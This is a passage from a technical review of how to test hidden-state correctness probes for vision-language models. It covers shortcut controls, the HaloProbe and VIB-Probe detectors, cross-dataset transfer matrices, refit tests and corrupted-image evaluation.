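The remedy is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which states had which labels. A VLM builder can likewise shuffle the correctness labels separately within the "yes" answers and the "no" answers. In the example with 200 answers,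 the best possible probe on the shuffled labels would get about 0.725, only slightly below the real probe's 0.75.

### Keeping difficulty constant

Difficulty needs its own control because a probe that reads only difficulty can have a high AUROC. Dai and colleagues asked VLMs to choose a set of cards that satisfied several constraints, such as a budget and a required colour. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 99.75% of problems with two cards, 53% with four, 18% with six and 5.75% with eight. These rates imply that a score based only on the number of cards would have an AUROC of 0.90 across all 1,600 problems.

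Dai and colleagues therefore trained and tested their probes separately for each number of cards. For the same model, the average AUROC was 0.74 with four cards, 0.55 with six and 0.58 with eight. Pooling the results would have hidden how little the probe could predict on the harder problems.

Real questions have no card count to sort by, but the builder can remove differences in difficulty by comparing several sampled answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with text-only models. Across questions, surface features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, but the hidden states still carried some information about which of two answers to the same question was correct. With a VLM, the builder could sample "50" and "60" for one road sign and check which answer gets the higher score from a probe on an answer token.

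### HaloProbe

The controls so far test whether a probe relies on a shortcut. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tried to train a detector that relies on shortcuts less. It scores whether each object mentioned in a caption is in the image. Its inputs are attention weights and statistics of the next-token probabilities, not hidden states, but it can also learn shortcuts.

In captions for 5,000 COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended less to the image on average when it named an invented object than when it named a real one, which matches a common belief about VLMs. But at most positions in the caption, it attended to the image at least as much for invented objects as for real ones. The average was lower for invented objects because they tend to come late in a caption, when attention to the image has fallen.

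Real objects can get more attention on average than invented ones even if invented objects get slightly more at each position in the caption. Suppose real and invented objects get attention of 0.30 and 0.32 early in a caption, and 0.10 and 0.12 late in it. If 80% of real objects come early but only 20% of invented ones do, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

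Repetition is another confounder, meaning a factor related to both the signal and the label. VLMs attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

Position and repetition predict the label well by themselves. When random noise replaced all the internal features, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.935 for the full version. Because this information is useful, HaloProbe keeps it in a separate model rather than discarding it.

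The main network, f, receives the internal features together with position and repetition. Zohrabi and colleagues train it on data rebalanced so that, for any given position and repetition count, half the objects are real and half invented. Position then gives no clue to the label. A much smaller network, g, uses only position and repetition, and learns from the data in their natural proportions how often objects are real. The final probability that an object is real is

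p = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

which amounts to multiplying the odds from the two networks. If f = 0.6 for an object early in the caption, where g = 0.9, then p = 0.93. With the same internal evidence later on, where g = 0.5, p is just 0.6.

To test the method where the usual pattern fails, Zohrabi and colleagues selected invented objects from early in the captions (tokens 10–30) and real objects from late in them (tokens 110–130). An ordinary classifier trained on the natural data was right 52.7% of the time on these groups, close to guessing. HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, which is better but still poor, perhaps partly because g is misleading for these objects. The design would let a builder who knows the pattern has changed refit g on new labelled captions and keep f.

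Results for the main network by itself give a more modest picture of what rebalancing does:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | Natural | 89.8% | 0.922 |
| Balanced | Natural | 87.2% | 0.923 |
| Natural | Balanced | 72.5% | 0.876 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 77.6% | 0.877 |

Balancing the test data by position lowers the AUROC by almost 0.05 however the network was trained, so position had been contributing about that much. Balanced training raises accuracy on the balanced test by 5 points but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. It seems to have improved the network's threshold between real and invented much more than its ranking of them. Adjusting the threshold alone might have achieved much of the same gain.

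### Shortcuts nobody named

Each of these controls rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. A probe can pass the answer test and still depend on the object's name, or pass both the answer and name tests and still depend on the lighting. Sometimes one control can't separate two possible shortcuts. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) shuffled the contents of multiple-choice options while leaving the letters in order. If a model still favours the first option, this test can't show whether it prefers the first position or the letter A. A builder should choose controls according to what is likely to change in use. For a road-sign reader, that means at least the speed shown, the size of the sign and the time of day.

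A probe that passes every control may still use information that the model does not. In the eight-card problems, Dai and colleagues predicted from the hidden states whether a particular card belonged to the correct selection, with average AUROCs of 0.69–0.73, but the models chose a valid selection only 6–13% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the difference by intervening on the model. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar number of legs for an edited animal, a probe could find the true number in an intermediate layer about half the time. They then took the hidden state the edited picture produced at one layer and inserted it while the model processed the original picture. Inserting it in the middle layers hardly affected the answer. The effect more than tripled at one layer about three-quarters of the way through the model and stayed large after that.

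Information that the model doesn't use in its answer can still be useful to a monitor. If a middle layer encodes "three" and the model is about to answer "two", the mismatch is a good reason to defer. But the probe's score and the model's answer then depend on partly different information, so a change to the image could alter the score without changing the answer.

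## Testing the probe on other datasets and tasks

If the controls miss a shortcut, it may still show up on data where it no longer works, so the next step is to test the probe on datasets that weren't used to train it. For VLMs, the results range from a loss of a few hundredths of AUROC between similar sets of photographs to a gate that does worse than refusing every answer.

### The transfer matrix

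A single transfer result is hard to interpret because the two datasets may be unusually alike or unusually different. A better test is to train one probe on each of several datasets and evaluate every probe, with its weights fixed, on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal cells show each probe's performance on held-out data from its own training dataset, and all other cells show transfer results.

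Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, compare three cells at a time. SS is the source probe's AUROC on its own dataset, ST is its AUROC on the target dataset, and TT is the AUROC of a probe trained on the target. They define

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Suppose a probe trained on household objects scores 0.95 on them and 0.60 on road signs at night, a source drop of 0.35. If a probe trained on night-time signs scores only 0.64 on them, the target drop is 0.04, and night-time signs are hard for any probe of this kind. If the new probe scores 0.90, the target drop is 0.30, and the old probe is missing a usable signal. Many papers report only the source drop, which is 0.35 in both cases.

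Each column also needs scores for the other reliability signals (output confidence, self-consistency and the answer prior) on the same items. A probe that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 on new data is still worth having if output confidence scores 0.60 there, but self-consistency would be the better choice if it scored 0.85.

### Reading text in images

Yao and colleagues published one of the few full transfer matrices for VLMs, using four datasets about text in images. OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions on tasks ranging from locating words to understanding documents. SEED-Bench-2-Plus covers charts, maps and web pages, HierText covers text in photographs and documents, and EgoTextVQA consists of questions about first-person driving videos. Their best hidden-state probe was an ensemble of five small networks, each on a different layer, that decided by majority vote whether to accept an answer.

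They report abstention accuracy, the share of answers on which the gate does the right thing by accepting a right answer or refusing a wrong one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Probe trained on | OCRBench v2 | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | HierText | EgoTextVQA | Average on unseen sets | Self-consistency, same sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OCRBench v2 | 0.789 | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.631 |
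| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.501 | 0.763 | 0.563 | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.680 |
| HierText | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.709 | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.648 |
| EgoTextVQA | 0.587 | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.738 | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| Best constant rule | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.557 | 0.634 | | |

The last row is not in the paper but can be calculated from its published figures. Yao and colleagues also report effective reliability, which gives +1 for accepting a right answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for refusing. Subtracting this score from abstention accuracy leaves 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, whether the gate accepted or refused it, so the difference between the two averages is the model's error rate. On OCRBench v2 that is 0.789 − 0.231 = 0.558, which is also the abstention accuracy of a gate that refused everything. On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, where the model is right more often than wrong, accepting everything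 would score higher than refusing everything.

The probe trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus does very well on that dataset, scoring 0.763, but it scores only 0.501 on OCRBench v2, less than a gate that refuses every answer. Its average over the three unseen sets is 0.537, compared with 0.583 for the constant rules and 0.680 for self-consistency. Testing the probe only on charts, maps and web pages would not have revealed this weakness.

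The probe trained on OCRBench v2 does much better, beating the constant rule on all three unseen sets and averaging 0.668, against 0.631 for self-consistency. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its training data, which is plausible, but OCRBench v2 is also the largest dataset. After a 60/20/20 split, it supplies 6,000 training questions, while SEED-Bench-2-Plus supplies about 1,400. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the probe trained on about 970 HierText questions transfers slightly better than the one trained on about 2,900 EgoTextVQA questions. A fair test would retrain the probe on only 1,400 OCRBench v2 questions.

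On Gemma3-12B, the hidden-state probe averages lower than self-consistency on unseen datasets, whichever dataset it was trained on. Even the probe trained on OCRBench v2 averages 0.672, compared with 0.694 for self-consistency. Across both models, the probe has the higher average for one of the eight pairs of model and training dataset. In the 24 comparisons on individual datasets, it scores higher in 8, ties in one and scores lower in 15.

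These results seem inconsistent with the paper's description of them. In the abstract, Yao and colleagues write that their probes "generalize across various uncertainty sources and datasets", and in the discussion they claim "strong generalization capabilities" when the training data are diverse enough. The second claim rests on a different probe, which uses attention to the visual tokens. After training on OCRBench v2, it averages 0.675 over the two models, 1.8% more than self-consistency. But its advantage on Gemma comes from averaging over different datasets. The probe has no EgoTextVQA result for that model, so its average leaves out the dataset on which self-consistency did worst. On the two datasets with results for both methods, self-consistency scores 0.749 and the attention probe 0.703.

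The comparison with self-consistency is also flawed, because on two datasets the methods apparently weren't tested on the same items or with the same labels. The same subtraction gives error rates of 0.498 for self-consistency and 0.421 for the probe on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, and 0.501 and 0.557 on HierText. The error rates agree on OCRBench v2 and EgoTextVQA, where the probe trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus still scores far below self-consistency, at 0.501 to 0.709 and 0.547 to 0.662. The worst failure is therefore real, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

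The transfer results do not include output confidence. With a threshold tuned on each dataset's own validation data, output confidence scores 0.681 on EgoTextVQA, almost the same as the 0.680 of the probe trained on OCRBench v2. The probe had no such tuning, which counts in its favour.

Abstention accuracy also depends on the gate's threshold, so the matrix can't show how much of the drop to 0.501 a new threshold would fix and how much occurs because the probe is worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It is therefore better to report AUROC in every cell and abstention accuracy in a second table.

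### Between sets of everyday photographs

Transfer is much better when the datasets resemble each other. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained two probes on 20,000 questions from GQA and tested them, without refitting, on VQAv2 and POPE. All three datasets ask short questions about ordinary photographs. One probe, P(IK), takes the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and the other, SAPLMA, takes it at the last token of the answer. Both use the final layer, which the researchers fixed in advance. These are the AUROCs on unaltered images, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

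| Model | Signal | GQA (training set) | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-2B | P(IK) | 0.814 | 0.724 | 0.804 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.813 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| | Output confidence | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.779 |
| Molmo2-4B | P(IK) | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.819 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| | Output confidence | 0.745 | 0.798 | 0.700 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | P(IK) | 0.825 | 0.741 | 0.775 |
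| | SAPLMA | 0.851 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| | Output confidence | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.714 |
| Gemma-3-12B | P(IK) | 0.790 | 0.705 | 0.755 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| | Output confidence | 0.571 | 0.675 | 0.579 |

All sixteen transferred scores are at least 0.70. On average, P(IK)'s score drops by 0.07 when the probe is transferred to VQAv2 and by 0.01 when it is transferred to POPE, while SAPLMA's drops by about 0.06 on each. This is the best evidence that a correctness probe for a VLM can still work on a different dataset.

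Even so, output confidence is sometimes the better signal. Both probes beat it for every model on GQA, but on VQAv2 it beats both probes for three of the four models. The largest gap is for LLaVA-OneVision, where output confidence beats the better probe by 0.07. A builder who compared the signals only on GQA would choose the worse one for those three models on VQAv2.

The target drop is also unknown, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained no probes on VQAv2 or POPE. It may be large for POPE, since probes trained on POPE itself have exceeded 0.90 in several other VLMs, including two of the three that Mann and colleagues tested. A probe that scores 0.80 after transfer may therefore miss much of the available signal. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the mix of questions differ.

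The direction of transfer can matter as much as the pair of datasets. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports tests between POPE and Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs with labelled objects. The detectors use attention patterns instead of hidden states. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an existing detector, DHCP, scored 0.778 when transferred from POPE to VOC but 0.659 from VOC to POPE. The study's own detector scored higher in both directions, at 0.867 and 0.748, with the same gap between them. Testing only one direction could therefore mislead a builder about the other.

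### From yes-or-no questions to descriptions

Changing the form of the answer is a harder test. In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the Popular version of POPE, in which the absent objects are common across the whole dataset. They then applied the detectors to other yes-or-no questions and to longer descriptions, including M-HalDetect, a set of detailed image descriptions in which experts have marked the false segments. The performance of an ordinary hidden-state probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect.

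Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether 32.4% is a relative loss or a loss in percentage points. If the starting point is the probe's usual AUROC on POPE, about 0.95, the result would be 0.64 or 0.62, respectively, so the distinction makes little difference. The same type of probe reaches 0.77 when trained on M-HalDetect. Assuming the 0.95 starting point, a little over half of the decline comes from M-HalDetect being harder, and the remaining 0.13 to 0.15 is the target drop.

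Zhang and colleagues' own detector, VIB-Probe, declined less. Its input is the output of every attention head in every layer, which comes to 131,072 numbers per token for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With so many inputs, a probe can find features that fit the training labels by chance. They try to prevent this with an information bottleneck, which penalizes the probe for the information it keeps from its input.

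The detector first compresses its input into 256 numbers. For each one, a small network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the detector draws each number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and a linear classifier predicts from the 256 draws whether the text is hallucinated. The training loss is

prediction loss + β · ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

where the sum runs over the 256 numbers. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input costs nothing, but it is pure noise and carries no information. To carry information, μ has to vary with the input and σ has to shrink so that the noise doesn't drown it out. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, for instance, the expression after β comes to 2.3. Zhang and colleagues set β to at most 0.0003, so one such number adds 0.0007 to the loss and 256 of them add 0.18. The detector therefore gains by keeping a feature only when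 the feature improves its predictions by more than it costs. In use, the detector drops the random draws and takes the means.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck keeps signals that hold across domains and filters out "dataset-specific biases". The method only partly supports this conclusion. The penalty removes information that does little to predict the training labels, but a shortcut that predicts those labels well is kept. With a single training dataset, the loss does not distinguish such a shortcut from a general signal. For example, if most wrong answers in POPE-Popular are "yes", training would not push the bottleneck to discard the answer word.

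VIB-Probe also differs from the ordinary probe in both its bottleneck and its much richer input, so either could explain the better transfer. Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty in a separate test, and the area under the precision-recall curve on M-HalDetect fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But that test used training data from M-HalDetect, so it shows only that the penalty reduces overfitting within a dataset.

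### Why a good direction stops working

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from text-only language models and may not fully apply to VLMs, whose errors often begin in how they process the image.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, using each model's own answers. Probes transferred well among three factual datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or arithmetic datasets. The researchers then compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two factual datasets with good transfer between them, scored above 0.7.

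"Orthogonal" is somewhat too strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of these hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Values of 0.3 or 0.4 would mean that the tasks share part of a direction. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer performance across pairs of tasks, so it accounts for about a third of the variation.

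A little algebra explains why the two are related but not the same. Let w be the old probe's weights, d the average hidden state of right answers in the new dataset minus that of wrong ones, and Σ the covariance within each group. If the probe's scores are roughly normal in both groups, its AUROC on the new data is

Φ( w·d / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which is 0.5 at zero. The sign of w·d decides whether the old probe is better or worse than chance. How far apart the right and wrong answers lie in other directions doesn't matter to it at all.

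Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 among both right and wrong answers. The old probe uses only the first number, so its weights are w = (1, 0). In the new dataset, right answers average 0.5 lower than wrong ones on the first number and 2 higher on the second, so the difference in means is d = (−0.5, 2). The old probe's AUROC is Φ(−0.5/√2) = 0.36, which is below chance (0.5). A new probe with w = d reaches Φ(2.06/√2) = 0.93 on the same hidden states, so they do contain a strong correctness signal.

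In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found cases like this in real models. They trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, covering science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify. The average AUROC for each of eight text-only models was between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the same probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, always below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

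The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of only 0.08, yet the AUROC was 0.18 rather than the roughly 0.5 one might expect. This is consistent with the formula, because a good probe for the new dataset has weights Σ⁻¹d, not d, so the old weights w can be orthogonal to the new ones while w·d is still clearly negative. The cosine between two probes is therefore a useful clue about transfer, but transfer still has to be measured directly.

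### The refit test

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the hidden states may no longer encode whether the model's answer is correct, or they may encode it differently. The most direct way to find out which is to refit the probe on the new dataset.

The test needs labelled answers from the new dataset. The builder splits them by image into a training set and a test set, then trains a new probe on the training set, using the same layer, token, type of classifier and procedure for choosing the penalty as for the old probe. The builder then evaluates both probes on the test set. If the old probe gets 0.55 and the new one 0.85, the signal is there but its direction has changed. If both get 0.55, this kind of probe can't find a signal at that layer and token.

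Cho and colleagues refitted probes on every dataset in their study, and these reached 0.79–0.95 on the claims to verify, 0.63–0.96 on the science questions and 0.61–0.89 on the common-sense ones. The low ends of the last two ranges show that refitting doesn't always work. In the best models, though, the signal was clearly present on datasets where the old probe had scored close to chance. Stacey and colleagues saw the same pattern in other text-only models, but neither group has shown it for VLMs. The diagonal of Yao and colleagues' matrix also suggests this pattern. On OCRBench v2, a probe trained on that dataset gets 0.789, while one trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus gets 0.501. However, these scores are abstention accuracies, which don't separate the effect of a changed direction from that of a badly placed cut-off.

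A refitted probe may score well because it has learned a new shortcut. The score of 0.99 on HaluEval is high enough to suspect this, since Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the dataset rather than the model's own. If the false answers share a style, a probe can learn that style instead of correctness. The refitted probe therefore needs the same controls for the answer text, the question and the image as the original.

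A failed refit is also ambiguous. The most common reason may be a shortage of wrong answers. Jafar and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on nine medical question datasets. On one of them, iCliniq, only 8 of 130 test answers were wrong. The probe trained on iCliniq scored 0.479, while one trained on the other eight datasets scored 0.833 on the same answers. Someone who looked only at the refit would have concluded that the signal was missing. Before concluding this, it makes sense to collect more errors, try a few other layers and tokens, and fit a small network as well as a linear probe.

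A simpler classifier needs fewer labels. Cho and colleagues reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, then scored each answer by whether its hidden state was closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones. On GPT-2, a small early model, this method reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. On a model with 7 billion parameters and 400 examples, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression. For a first check on a new dataset, a few dozen labelled examples may be enough to tell an AUROC of 0.5 from one of 0.8, as long as a good share of them are wrong answers.

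### Training on several datasets

If a probe trained on one dataset learns a direction specific to that dataset, training on several at once should favour a direction they share. Cho and colleagues tested this by training on three datasets and testing on a fourth. All five instruction-tuned models improved, reaching an average AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91 on unseen datasets. Mistral-7B rose from 0.394 to 0.806, and Qwen2-7B from 0.660 to 0.905. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05, which could be because they were the smallest models or because they were the only ones without instruction tuning.

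Azizian and colleagues got much worse results from the same idea. They trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it performed well below a probe trained on that target dataset. A weighted sum of the six existing probes also fell short, even with the weights optimized using labels from the target, as did a set of 16 small networks with a gate that chose among them.

The difference probably lies in how far the target was from the training data. Cho and colleagues used collections of short factual questions and claims with ready-made answers. Azizian and colleagues asked probes to move from trivia to arithmetic, on answers the model had written itself. The results of Jafar and colleagues fit this explanation, since they varied the distance within one study:

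| Training data | Medical questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---:|---:|
| One other dataset of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets of the same kind | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The same, with 250 random features | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| The target dataset | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Training a probe on several pooled datasets of the same kind as the target worked about as well as training it on the target itself. Transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension averaged 0.500 and 0.489, no better than guessing, so more data from one kind of task apparently doesn't help with the other.

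Surprisingly, keeping only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, chosen at random, improved transfer for both kinds of question (third row of the table). Selecting the 250 features carefully gave AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.807, but the advantage over random selection was within the statistical uncertainty. Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting how closely the probe can fit the peculiarities of its training data, which may also be part of what the bottleneck in VIB-Probe does.

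Jafar and colleagues also tried to adapt a probe without new labels, using CORAL, which transforms the training hidden states so that their covariance matches that of unlabelled examples from the target. With one set of 250 features, CORAL raised the AUROC on medical questions from 0.657 to 0.691 but lowered average precision, which puts more weight on the riskiest answers. It made the probe worse on reading comprehension. This would be expected if the main problem is the direction that separates right from wrong answers, because unlabelled examples contain no direct information about that direction.

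### What to do about each pattern

A builder can keep a probe that performs nearly as well as the target-trained probe across its row and beats the other signals in each column, but the threshold still needs checking on the new data. The transfer from GQA to POPE may be such a case for Gemma-3-12B.

If a column is low in every row, including the diagonal, even a probe trained on that dataset predicts correctness poorly, so more training data from elsewhere is unlikely to help. The builder should first try other layers and tokens, then use self-consistency or output confidence for those questions if either does better than the probe. If neither does, the gate should defer.

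High values on the diagonal and low values elsewhere suggest that each dataset has its own direction. When the task is known, as when one app reads receipts and another reads road signs, the simplest remedy is to train a separate probe for each task. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on one task slightly outperformed a single probe trained on all seven, even on tasks in the joint probe's training data. When the tasks arrive mixed together, a jointly trained probe is more practical, with a strong penalty or a reduced set of features. Its training data should include some labelled examples from every kind of task the system will handle, because pooling has generally worked poorly on kinds of task missing from the training data.

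An AUROC well below 0.5 is worse than one near 0.5, because the gate is then more likely to pass wrong answers than correct ones. Reversing the score would fix that one result but could ruin the others. The builder should stop using the probe on that kind of data until they have refit it with new labels.

Sometimes one row is much better than the rest, as with OCRBench v2. That dataset is a good core for a joint training set, and the weak rows show what to add to it. Reporting the best row's average as the expected performance on new data would be too optimistic, because choosing the highest of many scores tends to favor rows that scored well partly by chance. The same problem arises when choosing the best of many layers. At least one dataset should stay out of the matrix until every choice is final.

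In the study by Yao and colleagues, a transferred probe does worse than self-consistency or output confidence on most unseen datasets. Given such results, the cautious default is to use the probe only on kinds of data where it has passed a test. Elsewhere, the system can use self-consistency or output confidence, which need no training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this policy would use the SEED-Bench-2-Plus probe on charts and maps, where it scores 0.763, but not on OCRBench v2, where it scores 0.501.

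Replacing the VLM requires training a new probe. *HalluWord* (2026) explains that two models' hidden states can differ in length, and even those of equal length at the same layer may not use the same coordinates. When Cho and colleagues tried to move probes between text-only models, transfer between two different families scored 0.44–0.48. The questions and images can be reused, but the new model will get different questions wrong, so its answers need new labels and the whole matrix has to be measured again.

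## Testing the probe on degraded images

Two datasets in a transfer matrix can differ in their questions, their images and the model's error rate, so a drop in AUROC between them has many possible causes. A corruption test starts with a dataset the probe already handles well and degrades the images by a known amount without changing the questions, so any change in AUROC comes from the images.

The builder first picks the kinds and strengths of degradation that the system will encounter in use. They then run the VLM again on every degraded image, label every new answer, and report AUROC separately for each kind and strength. Labelling is the easiest step to get wrong.

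### Choosing the corruptions

For a road-sign reader, the list of degradations would include darkness, glare, motion blur, rain on the lens and heavy compression. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, made a similar list for phone cameras, with six degradations at three strengths each. Ferdous simulated low light, for example, by multiplying the brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15 and adding noise. To match the strengths to real use, a builder can measure the brightness and sharpness of a few hundred frames from the car's camera. Artificially darkened photographs only approximate photographs taken in the dark. Real conditions also combine problems, such as rain at night, so a small set of real bad photographs is a useful check.

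Some alterations change the correct answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) point out that rotating an image can change the answer to a question about which way a turtle is facing, but not to one about whether a man is wearing a grey suit. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) left out motion blur and zoom blur because these might change what a picture means, for instance by making a parked car appear to be moving.

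Strong corruption can also make a question unanswerable. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, argue that heavily corrupted images are inherently ambiguous, not just unfamiliar to the model. If people can't read a sign in a darkened photograph either, the system should defer. Builders should group such images separately and report how often the gate defers on them.

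### Relabelling every answer

When the image changes, the model may give a different answer, and the old label then describes an answer that no longer exists.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Their test set, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Over 13 VLMs, the results were:

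| Answer on clean image | Answer on corrupted image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Anyone who reused the clean labels would mislabel the middle two groups, about 17% of the pairs.

These errors add noise and also favour probes that ignore the corruption. A perfect probe would give a score of 1 to every answer that is right on the corrupted image and 0 to every other answer. Judged by the clean labels, it would accept 76.8% of the "right" answers and reject 90.0% of the "wrong" ones, for an AUROC of 0.83. A probe that ignored the corruption and always gave the score that would be correct for the clean image would get an AUROC of 1.00 on the clean labels, although its true AUROC on the corrupted images would be only 0.84.

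The 17% is probably higher than in ordinary data, since Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those whose answers changed most under corruption. But severe corruption can have a much larger effect. In Ferdous's study, Qwen2-VL-2B chose the correct dish from four options for 99% of clean food photographs but only 22% of the darkest ones. At least 77 of every 100 correctness labels from the clean photographs would therefore be wrong for the darkest versions.

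New labels can contain errors too. *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a later paper by the same researcher, tested the same model at the same precision and darkness, apparently on the same 100 photographs, and found an accuracy of 60% instead of 22%. That difference is much too large to be chance, and neither paper explains it. One possible cause is a difference in how the two studies matched answers to options. The later one accepts a bare reply such as "Beignets" when the model ignores the requested format. If the earlier one missed some correct replies, its AUROC in the dark would be unreliable too.

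Degraded images also produce more refusals, such as "I can't tell from this picture". In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), some recent models refused 46–71% of questions whose images made them uncertain, compared with 1–3% of clean ones. If the builder labels refusals as wrong answers, a probe can reach a higher AUROC just by detecting the wording of a refusal. Borszukovszki and colleagues, who checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, counted refusals as neither right nor wrong. A builder can likewise leave refusals out of the AUROC and report the refusal rate separately.

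### Reporting each severity separately

Ferdous measured output confidence, not a probe, but the results show why severities need separate rows. These are the figures for Qwen2-VL-2B as the photographs got darker:

| Brightness | Accuracy | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| × 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| × 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| × 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Confidence ranked answers well at the first three levels and poorly at the last, where the model made most of its mistakes. Accuracy fell by 0.77 from the unchanged to the darkest photographs, but average confidence fell by only 0.057. The four AUROCs average 0.86, which does not describe any of the conditions well.

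Pooling the answers before computing AUROC would be even more misleading. With 100 answers at each level, a score that measured only the brightness of the photograph would have an AUROC of 0.93 on all 400 answers, because 78 of the 88 wrong answers come from the darkest photographs. Yet it couldn't separate right from wrong answers at any one level. The same thing happens when a test mixes easy and hard questions.

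A brightness meter is still useful, and Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the VLM processes the image. A builder should also include this check among the baselines, because a probe that reaches 0.93 on the pooled photographs may only be detecting darkness, which a few lines of code can do without access to the model's hidden states.

The first two rows of the table also rest on very few errors. With about 100 photographs and an accuracy of 0.99, the model gave one wrong answer, so an AUROC of 0.92 means that this answer scored below about 91 of the 99 right ones. The reported 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is too narrow because Ferdous computed it by resampling the answers, which can only repeat the same mistake and can't show how another mistake would score. Where the model made no mistakes, as with the mildest motion blur, AUROC is undefined. More photographs and harder questions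 would both help.

### How mild changes affect answers and confidence

Even changes that people would barely notice can alter a VLM's answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes", but after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered "no".

They tested 27 alterations of each image, including shifts of up to 16 pixels, slight cropping, rescaling to 90%, rotation by 30 degrees and distracting text written over the image. On NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photographs, a single alteration changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 7% of the time, and at least one of the 27 changed it for 36% of the images. Sideways shifts alone changed the answer for 17% of the images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19% with GPT-4o, a much larger closed model from 2024. Answers therefore need relabelling even at the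 mildest severity.

An answer that stays the same under all these changes is more likely to be right. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted 71% of the original questions as visually stable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 88% of those correctly, compared with 79% of all the original questions, which implies only about 56% on the rest. Used as a yes-or-no reliability signal, stability would have an AUROC of about 0.70. This is worse than a good probe on familiar data and requires many extra runs of the model, but it needs no training or access to hidden states.

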